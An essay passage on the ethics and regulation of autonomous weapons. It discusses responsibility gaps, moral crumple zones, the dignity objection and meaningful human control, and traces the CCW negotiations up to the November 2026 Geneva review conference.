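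Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the dead, because he thinks we owe even our enemies enough regard that someone should take responsibility for killing them. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are too young to bear all the blame.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, replied to such arguments that someone is still responsible when control of a particular engagement is lost, because whoever decided to use the weapon in that place must answer for the decision. This is often called *command responsibility*, but lawyers use the term more narrowly. Under that doctrine, a commander is guilty if she knew, or should have known, that her subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits drones badly because a drone can't commit a crime, so a commander who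 launched one would answer for her own decision to launch it.

Schmitt's reply works well for the farm lorry, where the commander failed to ask an obvious question. It also exposes a weakness in Sparrow's third step. Armies have long fired shells that sometimes land in the wrong place, and an officer who fires them into a village can't escape blame by saying she didn't choose where each one landed. Sparrow's argument applies only to a weapon so independent that its choices can't be traced to its users, yet not independent enough to take the blame itself. Probably no weapon in service fits this description.

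Some of the gap remains even when everybody takes reasonable care. Suppose careful testing shows that a weapon is wrong in one attack out of 20. A commander who uses it 1,000 times should expect about 50 wrongful attacks, yet before each one she can truthfully say she was 95% sure of the target. Trials that examine one attack at a time might acquit her in all 50 cases, although she knew roughly how many wrongful attacks there would be. She and the officials who approved the weapon are responsible for accepting that error rate. Criminal courts aren't well suited to judging that decision, and an inquiry into the whole campaign would be better.

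### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries about the opposite outcome, in which someone is blamed unfairly. She argues that when a complicated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the failure, while the system and the organisation behind it keep their reputations. She calls the operator's position a *moral crumple zone*, after the front section of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

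One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had moved. The operators concluded it was shut and took the wrong action for over two hours. Many accounts blamed the accident on their mistakes, although the control panel had given them good reason to think the valve was closed.

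A later accident in Tempe, Arizona, is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had switched off the car's own emergency braking. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been careless, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had given her the same kind of monitoring job the Patriot crews had, watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

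Sparrow fears that nobody can fairly be blamed, while Elish fears that an institution will blame somebody anyway. Both could be right about the farm lorry. If responsibility is spread across a supplier, a test range and a headquarters, an army under pressure may find it convenient to put most of the blame on the operator, who had five seconds to decide whether to press a button.

Sparrow's and Elish's remedies can conflict. A government might respond to Sparrow by requiring a named officer to approve every attack and answer for it. That would close the responsibility gap on paper, but if the officer has 20 seconds for each target and can't see the intelligence behind it, the rule would also create a moral crumple zone. Elish's concern leads to a different rule, that people should answer for an attack only to the extent that they could have changed it. In the lorry case, this would move most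 of the inquiry to the commander, the supplier's threshold and the official who thought one person could watch twelve drones.

Armed forces don't always punish their operators. The captain of the *Vincennes* received a medal, and the Navy's inquiry still cleared Aegis. A crumple zone can therefore protect a weapon's reputation even when nobody goes to prison. This may be the more common result in war, because an army that wants to protect its people has an interest in calling their errors understandable.

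### If the weapon made no mistakes

The problems discussed so far come from errors, but Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised an objection that would apply even to a weapon that made none. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he accepted that autonomous weapons might do better than soldiers in some respects, but called for a moratorium while governments considered the issues. One of his concerns was that a machine doesn't understand life or death and shouldn't decide who dies. In later work he argued that such a weapon violates human dignity because it treats the victim as an object that meets a set of criteria, and the victim has no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

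One reply to the dignity argument is that people under attack care much more about being spared than about who decides. Suppose soldiers kill 1,000 enemy fighters in a campaign and 80 civilians by mistake, while a perfect automated weapon would kill the same fighters and no civilians. Anyone who rejects the weapon for the sake of dignity accepts 80 civilian deaths so that people, rather than software, can choose the 1,000 fighters. Few of those civilians would be likely to agree if asked beforehand.

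This reply is strong, but it treats the fighters' deaths as fixed. A perfect weapon would kill every fighter the law allows it to, whereas some soldiers would hold back, like the one in Crogan's discussion who won't shoot an enemy who is washing. Some of the 1,000 fighters might therefore be spared if people made the decision. Nobody knows how many, and the number could easily be smaller than 80, but the comparison still has to include them.

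A further difficulty with Heyns's objection is that it could also apply to ordinary weapons. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider each man in it, and none of the men can appeal to the crew. If killing without individual judgement violates dignity, much of modern warfare already does so. A defender of Heyns could answer that somebody at least judged that particular trench worth attacking at that time. An officer who fires a missile at a known warship makes the same kind of judgement, so the objection seems to apply mainly to weapons that search widely for people and choose among them later.

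Elke Schwarz offers a version that depends less on what victims want. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), she and Neil Renic dispute the claim that killing without emotion is morally better. They look at the history of systematic killing, in which organisations sorted people into categories and processed them by routine. They argue that autonomous weapons, like those earlier systems, tend to make their users value people in the target category less and lose some of their own capacity for moral judgement. Both effects would weaken restraint over time, even if every attack were lawful.

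Sparing civilians this year doesn't refute that argument, because an army that has lost its restraint may later attack more kinds of people. But the history is less conclusive than it looks, because regimes that killed systematically usually despised their victims before they organised the killing. The routine may have been more a result of their contempt than a cause of it. Neither Schwarz's prediction about restraint nor Crogan's about skill has long-term evidence to support it.

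### Meaningful human control

Campaigners have tried to address both responsibility and dignity with a single demand, for *meaningful human control*. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. The demand is that people have enough understanding of an attack, and enough time and power over it, for the decision to be truly theirs. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, another UN rapporteur, wrote that weapons requiring no such control should be prohibited. Their report was about the policing of public assemblies, where drones built for war could also be used.

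As Suchman explains, campaigners added the word "meaningful" to rule out the idea that any human oversight would count. Her chapter gives a scale by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against these weapons, which runs from most control to least:

1. A person examines and selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
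4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey argues that only the first level, and possibly the second, gives people the minimum control they need. The scale is useful because it puts the veto, which armies often present as a safeguard, close to the bottom. If the officer does nothing, the weapon kills the target at level 4 but not at level 3.

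But the levels mostly describe who does what, not how well they do it. An officer who picks 50 names from a list of 100 is at level 2, and a colleague who approves the names one at a time is at level 3. If the first spends ten minutes on the whole list and the second spends an hour on each name, the second has far more control. Michael Horowitz and Scharre, in a passage that Suchman cites, propose conditions that better reflect how much control a person has. Operators should make informed and conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the attack is lawful. The army should also have tested the weapon and trained the operators to use it.

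An army could satisfy even these conditions on paper. A trained operator who consciously presses a button after receiving a summary of the intelligence would meet them, so critics think meaningful human control can become a formality. Bode and Tom Watts reached this conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems already in use. They argued that decades of practice had reduced the operator's role in particular decisions to very little, while governments went on treating such systems as acceptable. If diplomats take existing practice as their standard, a treaty might accept this minimal role as meaningful control.

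The political geographer Louise Amoore goes further and calls the human in the loop "an impossible subject", in a phrase Suchman quotes, because data and software have already shaped what that person sees before any decision. This seems too strong. People have always made decisions using maps and reports prepared by others, and some arrangements clearly leave them better able to notice a mistake. The demand for meaningful control is still worth making if it includes numbers, such as a minimum time for each target or a maximum share of known civilians that reviewers may approve as targets in a test.

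### Control over the war itself

Suchman has a different reservation about the demand for meaningful human control. She argued in a 2016 briefing that fully automated weapons could not obey the laws of war. In her 2025 chapter, *Il/legal War*, she says this argument left open who is accountable when armed forces use weapons. Meaningful human control was a way of addressing that question, and she still considers it vital. But in her view it assumes that people can fight a war rationally and keep it under control if they control the weapons well enough. It also directs attention to the operator and away from whoever started the war. She therefore wants to extend the idea from military operations to democratic governance, so that the relevant humans include "all of us in whose names warfighting is conducted".

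Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw a memo from the US National Security Agency asking for help monitoring the private communications of UN delegates. The United States wanted information to help it win support for a Security Council resolution on the war. Gun leaked the memo, and the *Observer* published it on 2 March. She confessed to protect her colleagues, and prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act. The government dropped the case when her lawyer threatened to demand disclosures that would put the legality of the war on trial. By then the invasion had gone ahead on the basis of false evidence about Iraqi weapons, despite enormous protests around the world.

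People made that decision with plenty of time and no autonomous weapons involved, and it was still among the most destructive of the century so far. This is a good reason to doubt that keeping humans in control is enough. Suchman concludes that societies need institutions that can hold governments to account for starting a war, and she asks whether meaningful control might include refusing to use a weapon at all because the war is illegal.

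The case is less simple as an argument for democratic governance, because elected representatives approved the war. The US Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, and the House of Commons voted for the war by 412 to 149. But most of these legislators relied on summaries of intelligence that they had no means of checking, much like the officer who has 20 seconds and a name on a screen. Democratic approval can become a formality for the same reasons that human approval of a target can. To prevent this, legislators would also need independent access to the evidence and enough time to examine it.

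Extending accountability from individual attacks to the war itself also has a drawback. The laws of war deliberately separate whether a war is legal from how soldiers fight it, so that both sides must protect civilians whoever is in the right. If lawyers made the legality of each attack depend on the legality of the war, soldiers on the side that broke the law would have less reason to be careful. Suchman doesn't propose this, and the two forms of accountability can coexist. But a parliament that debates whether to go to war can't settle how long a drone may search a valley, so somebody has to set that limit separately. Governments have been arguing about such limits in Geneva since 2014.

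### The rules on the table

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, but governments have not agreed on rules specifically for them. Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The ICRC wants to ban those that directly target people or whose effects users can't predict, and to restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a ban on weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control.

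The ICRC's proposal would probably restrict the drone that hit the farm lorry, which was designed to search for trucks. Since 2021 the ICRC has suggested limiting such weapons' types of target and the area, duration and scale of their use, and keeping them away from places where civilians are present. An investigator would then not have to establish what the commander knew about the lorry, because she sent the drone to search over fields full of workers for four hours, which would itself break the rules. Such limits are easier to check than a demand for meaningful control, and they reduce the risk of both a responsibility gap and scapegoating.

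In 2023 the treaty's parties asked their group of governmental experts to continue its work and formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more room for interpretation than "meaningful" control does. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared from the text, and one delegation wanted to ban any system that doesn't allow for either kind of control. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin (2026) of Reuters in March that waiting too long would let technology overtake the talks.

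The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. It agreed on elements of an instrument but did not say whether the instrument should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, including 66 parties to the treaty.

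Votes at the UN General Assembly show broader support but are harder to interpret. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 with 164 votes in favour. The 2025 resolution had 156 supporters, and the October 2026 one had 163. Support has barely changed, but the texts, none of which is binding, have become stronger. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the 2025 one called for work "with a view to future negotiation", and the latest, as the ICRC described it to Anews, calls on states to negotiate an instrument.

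### What Geneva decided in November

The treaty's parties met for its Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). He had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. They wanted to finish within a year, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that relayed the *Guardian*'s account.

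The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and the group of experts may recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

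Nakamitsu is right that the parties have committed to producing something, for the first time in more than a decade of talks. But the mandate lets them produce a text with no legal force, and the same governments will still have a veto in 2028. The CCW has not adopted a new law regulating a weapon in 30 years, according to the *Guardian*.

Russia has long said that existing law is sufficient. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Russia and the United States, like other leading developers of these weapons, want fewer restrictions, and that activists accused both of blocking stronger language. The United States prefers its own policy, which calls for "appropriate" human judgement. China's position is less clear. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that combine several properties, including that nobody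 could stop them once they had started and that they could extend their own abilities by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so this ban would restrict very little.

Governments that want more could negotiate outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines faced the same consensus rule in the 1990s, so they left the CCW's process and signed a separate treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty greatly reduced the use of mines. In 2025, though, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would be exposed to the same pressure. It would still give courts and officers in member countries a definite rule for judging a commander who sends a drone to search farmland during the harvest.
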